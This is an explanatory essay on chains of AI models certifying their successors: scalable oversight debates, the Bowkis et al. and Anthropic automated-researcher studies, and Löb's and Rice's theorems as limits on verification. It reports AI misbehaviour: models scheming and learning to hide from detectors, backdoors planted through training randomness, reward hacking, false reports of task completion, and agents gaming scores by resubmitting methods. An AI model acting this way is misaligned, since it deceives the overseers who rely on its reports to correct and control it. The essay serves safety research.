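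The researchers calculated these rates from single games rather than by running whole chains, and they assumed that a Houdini that loses becomes a reliable Guard in the next game. They also told the models to misbehave, so the games don't show how models behave unprompted. An AI model decided who won the Wargames, and the models tested are now old. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for a real chain, but the trade-off behind them is more general. In this model of a chain, adding steps helps only when a checker has an advantage over an equally capable cheat.

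### Whether research is easier to judge than to do

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay about OpenAI's plans, Jan Leike argued that checkers do have such an advantage. He thinks evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, and that this probably holds for alignment research. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. His closest example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet when the conference tested its review process, committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

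The committees' agreement is only modest evidence that they were right, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on about 62.5% of them.

Leike gives counterexamples to the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Buyers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement works, so the market is full of poor ones. A malicious model could plant a backdoor in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. If reviewers are afraid to run some code, they might find it easier to rewrite it than to find a hidden flaw. The claim is therefore least certain when the author may be scheming and nobody can safely test the work.

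He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, people working without AI would be stuck too, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince the others. That is a fair reply to anyone who would rely on people alone, but colleagues have reasons to trust one another that may not apply to an AI model.

Leike's plan requires less of the first model than the induction does. The model has to help people make progress faster, and people discard any of its work that they can't rigorously evaluate. As long as they do so, they don't have to rely on one model to vouch for the next. This becomes difficult when models produce too much work for people to evaluate, or when the work is too hard for people to evaluate.

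Carlsmith would begin with research that people can check by experiment. He suggests that AI systems matching top human experts at this work could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods and interpretability. The best methods could then help people evaluate conceptual research, where experiments can't settle the answer. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first such system without conceptual advances they can't test. But experiments on oversight methods work best where the right answers are known, and Carlsmith acknowledges that such answers are harder to find in fields like philosophy.

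Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, set out a fuller version of the chain in 2025. In his example, a model imitates an expert working for three months. Copies of it build and check a model that imitates the same expert working for six months, and so on up to decades. Each model has to judge only a successor slightly different from itself. Clymer argued that errors need not accumulate, because trustworthy models would look for them, and a varied group of models would probably fail in different ways and notice each other's failures. Models that share blind spots would be less likely to notice them. Clymer worried most about a model that behaves well until it builds its successor, but he thought people had a better chance of detecting this than of judging a far stronger model directly.

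### Starting with a judge that makes mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that the first judge may be faulty. He imagined a funding organisation that wrongly expects human-level AI only around 2050. It holds essay contests to find out what it is getting wrong, but its judges always give the prize to someone who says that AI is even less dangerous than the organisation thinks. A model trained on those verdicts would learn to write reassuring essays. Training can turn an ability to recognise good work into an ability to produce it, but when the judges can't recognise good work, the model learns to exploit their weaknesses. Yudkowsky asked what method could get around this, though he didn't claim to have proved that none could.

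Clymer answered that people could train a model to change its mind in response to evidence as the most reasonable people do, then let it think for much longer than any person could. They wouldn't need to reward the right conclusions. The organisation's model might start out expecting human-level AI in 2050 and later correct itself. This training helps only if the judges can recognise good reasoning about the questions they get wrong. They might learn to recognise it on other questions, such as old forecasts whose outcomes they know, but then they have to assume that a model that reasons well about those also reasons well about AI.

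John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the whole plan rested on this kind of assumption. In his summary, developers train a model on tasks with checkable answers and hope that its skill carries over to checking the next generation of AI. Clymer said the summary was roughly right, though he would also train the model on tasks that are hard to check.

Wentworth also objected to the three-month example. Some work has to happen in order, so a group of copies working for three months can't always do what one researcher would do in six. If the copies work one after another, they lose information at each handover. Combining safe parts also doesn't guarantee a safe whole. He said that the research organisation Ought had run roughly this experiment years earlier and it had failed. Clymer conceded that the scheme was inefficient and said he meant it only as an illustration. He expected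 developers to get more capable models from ordinary training. But the objection about safe parts applies to any long chain, however its developers train the models.

Yudkowsky compared Clymer's plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on until the first group runs a government. Clymer replied that his chain depends on trust rather than control, since the later models could disobey but wouldn't want to. The weaker model then has to know what the stronger one will try to do, rather than be able to overpower it. Nobody can yet certify what a neural network will try to do.

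Critics in the same exchange asked what a company should do when it catches a new model scheming. Training the model until the detector stops flagging it may only teach the model to hide its scheming. One reply was to discard the model and train another in a different way. Suppose half of all new models scheme and the detector catches 90% of those. If the company keeps only models that pass, about 9% of them will be schemers. If it trains every model to pass, half of them could still be schemers. Discarding models is clearly better, but a company that tries enough training methods may eventually find one that produces schemers its detector misses.

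### Failing without scheming

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that the chain can fail even if no model in it schemes. In their paper, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in May, Agent *N* and human researchers work together on aligning a more capable Agent *N* + 1. They end with an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

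P(Agent *N* + 1 is not scheming | evidence)

If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys Agent *N* + 1, which then joins the research on Agent *N* + 2. Agents take over more of the work with each generation.

The plan could fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, people would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both aside and consider a third way the plan could fail, in which an assessment is convincing but wrong.

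Crisp tasks have clear standards of success, and fuzzy tasks don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, nobody can fully specify what a bus looks like, but people can tell whether a picture contains one. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. For example, researchers may train a small model to deceive people and then have to judge what the result reveals about Agent *N* + 1, the next model in the chain. They can't avoid such judgments, because they can't safely put Agent *N* + 1 in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. If they train agents on these flawed judgments, the agents will learn the flaws.

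People make such mistakes without AI too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon it. In physics, later experiments usually expose such errors. In alignment, however, a company may deploy a dangerous agent before anyone finds the error in its assessment.

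Bowkis and colleagues expect errors by AI agents to be harder to catch than human errors. Training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file containing a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", for example, revealing its purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce far more research than people can read, and some of it may use concepts people can't understand. In time, agents may also invent the measures of success that other agents work towards, so a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that uses it.

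As evidence that models already make serious errors, the paper cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which GPT-5.5 produced false reports of completion in 29% of samples. People caught those errors, so the tests don't show that AI errors are harder to catch than human ones. That claim is plausible, but the paper presents no experiment that compares how hard the two are to catch.

### Ten papers with one assumption

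An assessment can be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent *N* has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent *N* + 1 isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, their combined evidence makes scheming very unlikely. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and scheming would then be much more likely.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose people start out thinking scheming is 50% likely, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. Ten independent papers multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which reduces the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is, a scheming agent would produce the same favourable results as an honest one. The ten papers then multiply the odds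 against scheming by only about 5, and the probability of scheming is about 17%.

Researchers can easily see when two papers use the same technique, but they may miss a shared assumption. A new ability in an agent can also connect papers that were previously unrelated. If Agent *N* + 1 learns to influence its own training, all the papers that ruled this out fail together. A company could make the evidence easier to combine by asking an agent to pick the few most important papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

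The paper describes two ways to train agents for hard judgments, each with an unsolved problem. Developers could train an agent on a similar task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers could instead use scalable oversight, such as debate, to break a judgment into easier parts. But people would still have to judge some difficult parts, and existing methods can't reliably combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

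Bowkis and colleagues propose tests that would measure how serious these problems are. Most of them need tasks that are hard to judge but have known answers. Researchers could use questions that experts can settle and other people can't, or research finished after a model's training data ends. Their proposals include the following:

- Give an agent the notes and code from a finished project, have it continue the work, and compare its results with those of human researchers.
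- Have agents predict sets of related events, to see whether they allow for the connections.
- Have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team uses agents to find them.
- Have an agent replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies, and score these by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them.

The contest over hidden errors would provide the most direct evidence about the step from one agent to the next, because the first team knows where the errors are. The last proposal would give people less to read, but it wouldn't expose an error in the original papers, because new studies that repeated the error would score well.

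### Anthropic's automated researchers

Agents can already do some alignment research when its success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models from other developers. These included deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried each one on the small model for about 30 minutes.

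For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The measure of progress on a benchmark was

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 25% on another, its score for the two would be √(0.64 × 0.25) = 40%. If it made no progress on one of them, its score would be zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving a single result. This precaution was worthwhile, since methods that agents developed against only one benchmark didn't work more generally.

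The researchers then tested the methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The top method for each of the ten behaviours beat the untrained model, and methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced bad behaviour in nearly all tests run with Petri, a tool that has one model converse with another to provoke misbehaviour.

Whether these results avoid circularity depends on the measure:

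| Measure | What gave the verdict | Independent of AI judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks scored by fixed rules | A program | Yes |
| Benchmarks with free-form answers | Often a language model | No |
| Petri conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also led the conversations | No |
| Tests of general ability | A program | Yes |
| Rate of cheating by the agents | An AI monitor, then Claude Opus 4.8 | No |

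People inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before using it, which gives some assurance even about the benchmarks graded by models. The Petri results are weaker evidence, because one Claude model provoked and judged the behaviour that another Claude model had tried to correct. If both models misunderstood what counts as deception, the method could pass the test without removing the deception. On tests scored by programs, the small models kept most of their general ability, but their scores for following instructions fell after training for all ten behaviours, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

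After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers had made proposals for. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. The 2.4% includes only cheating that Claude could recognise in another Claude model's work, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

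One experiment came close to a single link in the chain. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher than Sonnet on an index of general ability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet was trying to raise that score, so the result is weaker evidence of good behaviour in general than success on an unseen benchmark would be. Sonnet also started with a model that had already had some training in good behaviour.

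These results don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues cite the Bowkis paper and say they chose tasks on which they could test methods with benchmarks rather than open-ended human judgment. Those benchmarks exist because people had already recognised the ten behaviours as problems. To vouch for a successor, a model must also find problems that nobody has described yet.

Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new problems will appear in the next generation of models, based on the problems found in earlier generations. People could check the predictions once the next generation arrived, which would give the predicting model a track record that didn't depend on another model's approval. That record would cover only problems that someone eventually noticed. If a new model hid a problem well enough, a forecast that missed it would still look correct.

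## What Gödel's and Löb's theorems say about certifying an equal

A company could require each model in a chain to prove that its successor is safe. If people could define "safe" exactly, which they can't yet do for a large model, and every model acted only on proofs, a model might try to approve its successor because both follow that rule. Gödel's and Löb's theorems rule out this argument when both models use the same axioms. They do not rule out several other arguments, but each of those has a drawback.

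### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A formal theory consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, all exact enough for a computer to check whether a text is a proof. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A theory is consistent if it doesn't prove both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including 0 = 1, so a theory is consistent exactly when it doesn't prove 0 = 1.

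PA is about numbers, but it can also express claims about proofs. A computer stores a proof as a string of digits, which is one very large number, and whether that number encodes a valid proof is a question of arithmetic. For a theory T that includes enough arithmetic, logicians write □A for the arithmetical statement that T proves A. The statement that T is consistent is then "not □(0 = 1)". Three rules hold for □:

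1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B, where A → B means "if A, then B".
3. T proves that if □A, then □□A.

Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem in 1931. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* counts it among the most important results in modern logic. It applies to any theory T that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list:

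if T is consistent, then T does not prove that T is consistent.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. For any such theory T and any statement A:

if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The implication □A → A means that if T proves A, then A is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if it also proves A.

Gödel's theorem follows in three steps, as Arbital's *Löb's theorem* points out:

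1. Suppose T proves that it is consistent, which is the statement "not □(0 = 1)".
2. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so T also proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If T proves this sentence, then A." Gödel showed how to write such sentences in arithmetic. Suppose T proves □A → A.

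1. Since S is equivalent to □S → A, rules 1 and 2 let T prove that if □S, then □(□S → A). By rule 3, □S also gives □□S, and by rule 2 these two together give □A. So T proves □S → □A.
2. Combining this with □A → A, T proves □S → A.
3. But □S → A is equivalent to S, so T proves S, and by rule 1 it proves □S.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves A.

A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, just as knaves on Barnett's island say they are knights. The theorems cause more trouble for an agent that has to decide whether to rely on proofs it hasn't seen.

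### An agent that wants an equal successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 manuscript on self-modifying AI. Suppose an agent manages a company's files, and an action is safe if it leaves at least one copy of every file. The agent takes an action only if T proves it safe. The agent is considering handing the job to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

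By reading the successor's code, the agent can establish that the successor will take an action *b* only if T proves that *b* is safe. To approve the successor, it has to conclude that *b* really will be safe, whichever action the successor chooses. It therefore needs T to prove this:

for every action *b*, if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.

Suppose T proves that any action T proves safe is safe. Wiping every disk is one possible action, so T proves that if T proves wiping the disks is safe, then wiping them is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves that wiping the disks is safe. T also proves that it isn't, because no copies would remain. T is therefore inconsistent and proves everything. If T is consistent, the agent can't approve its successor this way, even though the successor uses the same standard as the agent.

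Even a helper that takes no actions causes difficulty. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in T. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine can conclude that T proves A, but it can't infer A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed.

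A version of Löb's theorem still applies when proofs are limited in length. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) uses this version in a case where the theorem is helpful. Two programs each cooperate only if they find a short enough proof that the other will. By the theorem, both find a proof and cooperate, rather than simulating each other forever. "If provable, then true" holds here because finding a proof of cooperation causes these programs to cooperate, whereas a proof that wiping the disks is safe would not protect the files.

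### Why weaker successors work, and run out

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. The starting theory, T₀, might be PA with a description of the company's computers. T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that, for every action *b*, if T₀ proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe. T₂ is T₁ plus the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on.

An agent using T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉. The successor takes an action only if T₉ proves it safe, and by the extra axiom of T₁₀, any action T₉ proves safe is safe. This covers building another agent, since T₉ would have to prove that safe too. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the axiom is about T₉, not T₁₀ itself. But each replacement uses up one level, so after ten replacements the newest agent uses T₀, which has no axiom for approving an agent like itself.

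Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied similar series of theories and extended them beyond all the finite levels. An agent at the first infinite level could approve a successor at any finite level. But that successor must be at a specific level, such as 1,000,000, and each later successor must be at a lower level than the one before. A descending series of levels ends after finitely many steps, however high the first agent starts.

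This limitation matters little for a chain of known length. A short program can list the axioms for level one billion, which would allow a billion replacements. If everything T₀ proves is true, then the axiom T₁ adds is also true, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. Someone who accepts T₀ therefore has good reason to accept the rest. The series is inadequate only if the chain must have no fixed limit, or if a late successor needs an axiom that its predecessors dropped.

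Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found endless series of agents, each able to justify the next without their theories falling below a chosen strength. Weaver calls these constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", and his own construction has it too. It uses an endless countdown κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., in which each number is one more than the next but none has a stated value. Any finite part of the countdown can consist of ordinary whole numbers, so the axioms are consistent, but the whole countdown can't, because it would have to reach zero. The agents' rules for acting therefore depend on quantities that don't correspond to any actual number of steps.

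### Checking the proofs, or trusting a little less

The simplest way around the obstacle is for the first agent to keep control. Weaver suggests that the second agent only look for proofs, while the first checks each one and takes the action itself. A small kernel can do the checking. T then proves that each particular action is safe, and nobody needs the general claim that all of T's proofs are right. However, the first agent has to check every proof before acting, and some proofs may be too long to check. Weaver describes an agent that has a short proof that T proves A, while the proof of A itself is astronomically long.

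A designer could instead let the agent act whenever it can show that T proves an action safe, without seeing the proof. This solves the problems of the assistant and the very long proof, but it doesn't work for every general claim. T can prove that, for each number *g*, T proves "*g* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". If *g* doesn't encode one, a simple calculation shows this; if it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then conclude that no *g* encodes such a proof, it would have proved its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's theorem.

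Weaver's remedy is to add the concept of an "assertible" statement, meaning one that there is a perfect justification for asserting. The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems are assertible, and even that its own consistency is assertible. The agent may take an action if it proves that the action's safety is assertible. But one can't generally infer within the theory that an assertible statement is true, because that would bring back the contradiction. Weaver proves that the enlarged theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible if the original theory's axioms are true, which people still have to judge from outside the theory.

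### Arguing in a stronger theory

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, obtained statements of the form "if A is provable, then A" in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. Logicians call such a statement a reflection principle. The method uses two copies of the logic, an outer one in which people write proofs and an inner one that the outer one describes as a mathematical object:

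1. An earlier theorem shows that whatever the inner logic proves is true in every model of it. A model is a structure that gives the logic's symbols a meaning and makes its axioms true.
2. An added assumption lets the outer logic construct one such model.
3. A program takes a statement A and produces a proof that A has the same meaning in this model as it has outside.
4. If the inner logic proves A, then A is true in the model, and so A is true outside.

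The added assumption is that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach by combining smaller sets or collecting their subsets. Set theorists often study this assumption, but their usual axioms can't prove it unless those axioms are inconsistent. Proofs in the inner logic can't use it either, so the method doesn't automatically work a second time. Relying on inner proofs that assume *n* such cardinals requires an outer logic that assumes *n* + 1.

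Fallenstein and Kumar found a way to use the method repeatedly. They consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the part that decides which replacements to allow. Safe(*t*, *v*) means that version *v*, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for *t* updates. Before installing *v*, the system requires a proof that

for every *t*, if there are *t* nested cardinals of this kind, then Safe(*t*, *v*).

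Relying on this proof requires assuming one more cardinal than the proof does. But after the update, the system has one fewer update left to cover, so the two changes cancel and every version can apply the same requirement. For this to work, people have to assume from the start that there are *t* nested cardinals for every *t*. This would follow from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, which is a much stronger assumption.

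The published software contained about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof, but Fallenstein and Kumar left it to later work to build a system that modifies and verifies itself. *New paper* (2015), a post about this work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious, mainly from how HOL handles statements that apply to many types of object at once. A company that used the method would have to trust this software as well as the assumption about cardinals.

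### Theories that prove their own consistency

Dan Willard looked for theories weak enough to escape Gödel's theorem. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) describes how he adds an axiom stating that the theory is consistent. If someone added an axiom to PA stating that PA together with that axiom is consistent, the result would be inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. Some of Willard's theories avoid this because they can't prove that every two numbers have a product, though they can prove individual cases such as 6 × 7 = 42.

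This restricts how quickly numbers can grow. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, while squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. Gödel's argument encodes proofs about proofs as numbers, and those numbers soon become enormous. The restriction weakens the theories less than one might expect, because many of Willard's theories still prove every theorem of PA of the form "every number passes this test", once the theorem is rewritten without assuming that products always exist.

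Whether such a theory proves its own consistency also depends on what counts as a proof. According to *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013), some theories with unrestricted addition can prove their own consistency for semantic tableaux, which don't let a proof build on lemmas. For ordinary textbook proofs, no natural theory can prove its own consistency if it proves even that you can always add 1 to a number.

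These theories give an agent little reason to trust its successor. The declaration of consistency is an axiom, so someone who doubts the theory has the same reason to doubt the declaration. Willard's definition of a self-justifying theory also requires the theory to be consistent in fact, which people have to establish by other means. The agent also needs more than consistency. If PA is consistent, then so is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", and that theory proves something false. An agent using a consistent theory could still wipe the disks because of a false theorem.

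### Trusting later beliefs without certainty

A reasoner can also rely on probabilities instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives every statement of a formal language a probability and revises it each day, while a slower process produces proofs. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk by trading at its prices.

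A logical inductor's beliefs about PA show how this differs from proof. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day *n* to the claim that PA proves no contradiction in *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as *n* increases. But the probability it assigns to the claim that PA proves no contradiction at all does not approach 1.

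It also gives weight to its own later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a result that is roughly

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) > *p*) ≥ *p*

If a logical inductor learns that its later probability for A will be above 95%, it now gives A a probability of at least about 95%, even if its earlier probability was low. The later probability is based on more computation and more proofs, so this is a form of trust in a better-informed reasoner.

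A logical inductor can assign probabilities to self-referential statements without contradiction. Take the statement "on day *n*, this statement will have a probability below 80%", which is false if its probability that day is 90% and true if it is 10%. The inductor's probabilities for such statements approach 80%, so closely that no fast trading strategy can reliably detect which side of 80% they are on. But given that the probability on day *n* will be 80% or more, the statement is false, and the inductor should give it a probability of almost 0. The exact version of the trust result therefore uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one.

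Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. Its guarantees concern the long run, so they don't show its beliefs are reliable on any particular day. It doesn't choose actions, and the result covers its own later beliefs, not those of a successor with a different design. The result does show that trust in a later reasoner is possible without the certainty that Löb's theorem rules out. LessWrong's *Löb's theorem* describes the obstacle as a major focus at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016, and much less important after this work.

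### Equal proof strength and equal capability

In these theorems, two agents are equal if their theories prove the same statements. This equality of proof strength ignores how long the agents need to find a proof. Two models that write Lean proofs from the same axioms have equal proof strength, even if one proves Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and the other never does. A program that only lists T's axioms and adds "T is consistent" uses a stronger theory than T, but it can hardly do anything.

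The theorems therefore don't rule out an AI system certifying a more capable one. A slow agent using T₁ can approve a much faster and more inventive agent that uses T₀. But an agent may be unable to approve an exact copy of itself this way, even though the copy is no more capable.

Milawa, a theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, puts the distinction to use. A user can replace its whole proof checker by supplying a proof that the old checker could also prove everything the new one accepts. The new checker may be far faster, but it can't prove anything new. Löb's theorem is no obstacle, because the proof only compares the two checkers and doesn't have to show that what they accept is true. Users therefore have as much reason to trust the new checker as they had to trust the old one, but no more.

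An agent can also prove things about an equal that don't depend on the equal's proofs being right. For example, T may well prove that a filter on the successor's commands never lets the successor delete the last copy of a file. For this to work, people have to identify each kind of harm in advance and find a filter that blocks it.

### Agents that act on evidence

Today's AI systems seldom require a proof before changing themselves. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) describes language models that revise their own answers, train on data they generated and rewrite the software around them. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues examine coding agents that edit their own code. The usual method favours versions with high benchmark scores, but they found that a high score doesn't reliably predict whether a version will go on to produce good improvements,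 a measurement problem that doesn't involve Löb's theorem.

The best argument that the theorems don't matter for such systems is that evidence doesn't follow the rules that Löb's proof depends on. Suppose an agent acts on anything it considers at least 95% likely. It may be 95% sure of A and 95% sure that A implies B, yet only 90% sure of B. Rule 2 then fails, and so does Löb's proof. Relying on proofs wouldn't remove uncertainty about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that proofs about an agent's surroundings depend on assumed probabilities for its observations, which makes them no more reliable than statistical calculations. If there is a 1% chance that the agent's description of the company's computers is wrong, any doubt about the consistency of PA is negligible by comparison.

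Some defenders of research on the obstacle, however, argue that only proofs could make a very long series of self-modifications safe. For a billion modifications to have a 99% chance of all going well, each can have only about a 1 in 100 billion chance of failure. Showing this by testing would take about 300 billion independent tests of each modification, without a single failure. A designer who turned to proofs instead would soon have to deal with Löb's theorem.

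The problem also extends beyond arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that rules like the three for □, combined with self-referential statements, are enough to derive Löb's theorem. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief include such rules, along with the assumption that whatever an agent knows is true or that its beliefs are consistent. These logics become inconsistent once self-reference is allowed, so the paper proposes two weaker ones. The inconsistency is a good reason to distrust the standard logics as descriptions of an ideal reasoner. But they treat belief as all or nothing, and the result doesn't carry over directly to an agent with degrees of confidence.

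The argument from a billion modifications makes a strong case against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't show that proofs would be enough, because the risk that a proof's description of the world is wrong would probably be far larger than 1 in 100 billion. With neural networks, people would also first have to work out which rule the successor follows. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent knows this rule exactly and only has to judge whether it is good enough, but nobody can read such a rule from the weights of a large model. If people could, they could have the first model use a theory several levels higher than its successors need, and Löb's theorem would not prevent a chain of ten models.

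## Undecidability arguments against verifying AI

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about an equal. Some writers make the broader claim that no procedure can certify an advanced AI system as safe. They argue that safety is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is safe. If undecidability did rule out certification, the engineer's search for a better checker would be hopeless.

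### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem: will a given program, run on a given input, ever finish? The proof goes back to a paper by Alan Turing from 1936. Suppose a program H always answered this question correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's code as its input and works as follows:

1. D uses H to find out whether the program would finish if it received its own code as input.
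2. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.

When D receives its own code as input, it runs forever if H outputs that D will finish, and it stops if H outputs that D will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs compute. His theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's results and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Marks every correct answer as correct" is an example. Suppose a tool could decide this for every scoring program. It could then also solve the halting problem for any program M and input *w*:

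1. Take a scoring program Q that does mark every correct answer as correct.
2. Write a new program N that first runs M on *w*, ignores the result, and then does whatever Q does.
3. If M finishes, N behaves like Q and has the property. If M never finishes, N never gives a mark and lacks the property.
4. The tool's verdict on N therefore reveals whether M finishes, which no program can do in every case.

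The same proof works for other properties. If a program that never produces a result has the property, Q must be a program that lacks it. *Rice's Theorem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, concludes that no fully general procedure can check code for bugs.

The theorem rules out a procedure that covers every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong, but it allows procedures that meet any two of these requirements. For example, a tool that answers "don't know" in difficult cases can cover every program without ever being wrong.

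### From every program to one AI system

In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this kind of argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They considered a program that runs another program and then does something unsafe. The first program is unsafe if and only if the second finishes, so no general test for unsafe programs can exist. They added that a superintelligent machine might run any program as part of its work.

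The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement either, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. It adds that engineers want to verify particular programs, and that they could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary ones. CSER accepts that a complex system may still be unpredictable in practice. Building such a restricted system is harder now that coding agents constantly write and run new programs, but a company can still limit what those programs can do. Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also disputes that Rice's theorem applies in general to traits such as being contained or moral.

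A reply to the forum post *Design, Implement and Verify* gives an example of a program that is hard to verify. A calculator takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and runs another program, T, for *a* steps. If T has finished by then, the calculator returns *a* + *b* − 1. Otherwise it returns *a* + *b*. The calculator adds all numbers correctly if and only if T never finishes, so deciding whether such calculators work is as hard as the halting problem, but nobody who wants a calculator writes one this way.

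Rice's theorem covers so many properties that new impossibility results are easy to derive from it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it counts as an artificial general intelligence. The same reasoning shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it adds correctly, yet people still build reliable calculators.

### A verdict the system cannot give

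A more precise argument starts from people's trust in a system. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, define three properties:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
- A system is trusted by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system is human-level if it can solve every case for which a person has a provably correct solution.

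They prove that no system can have all three. Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs always finish, and suppose for simplicity that A itself always gives an answer or abstains. Panigrahy and Sharan build a program G that refers to itself:

1. G runs A on the question "Does G always finish?"
2. If A answers yes, G runs forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, G stops.

If A answered yes, G would run forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never answers yes, so G always stops. People who trust A assume it is accurate, so they can prove in a few lines that G always stops. A can't give that answer, so it isn't human-level. A longer version of the proof covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever.

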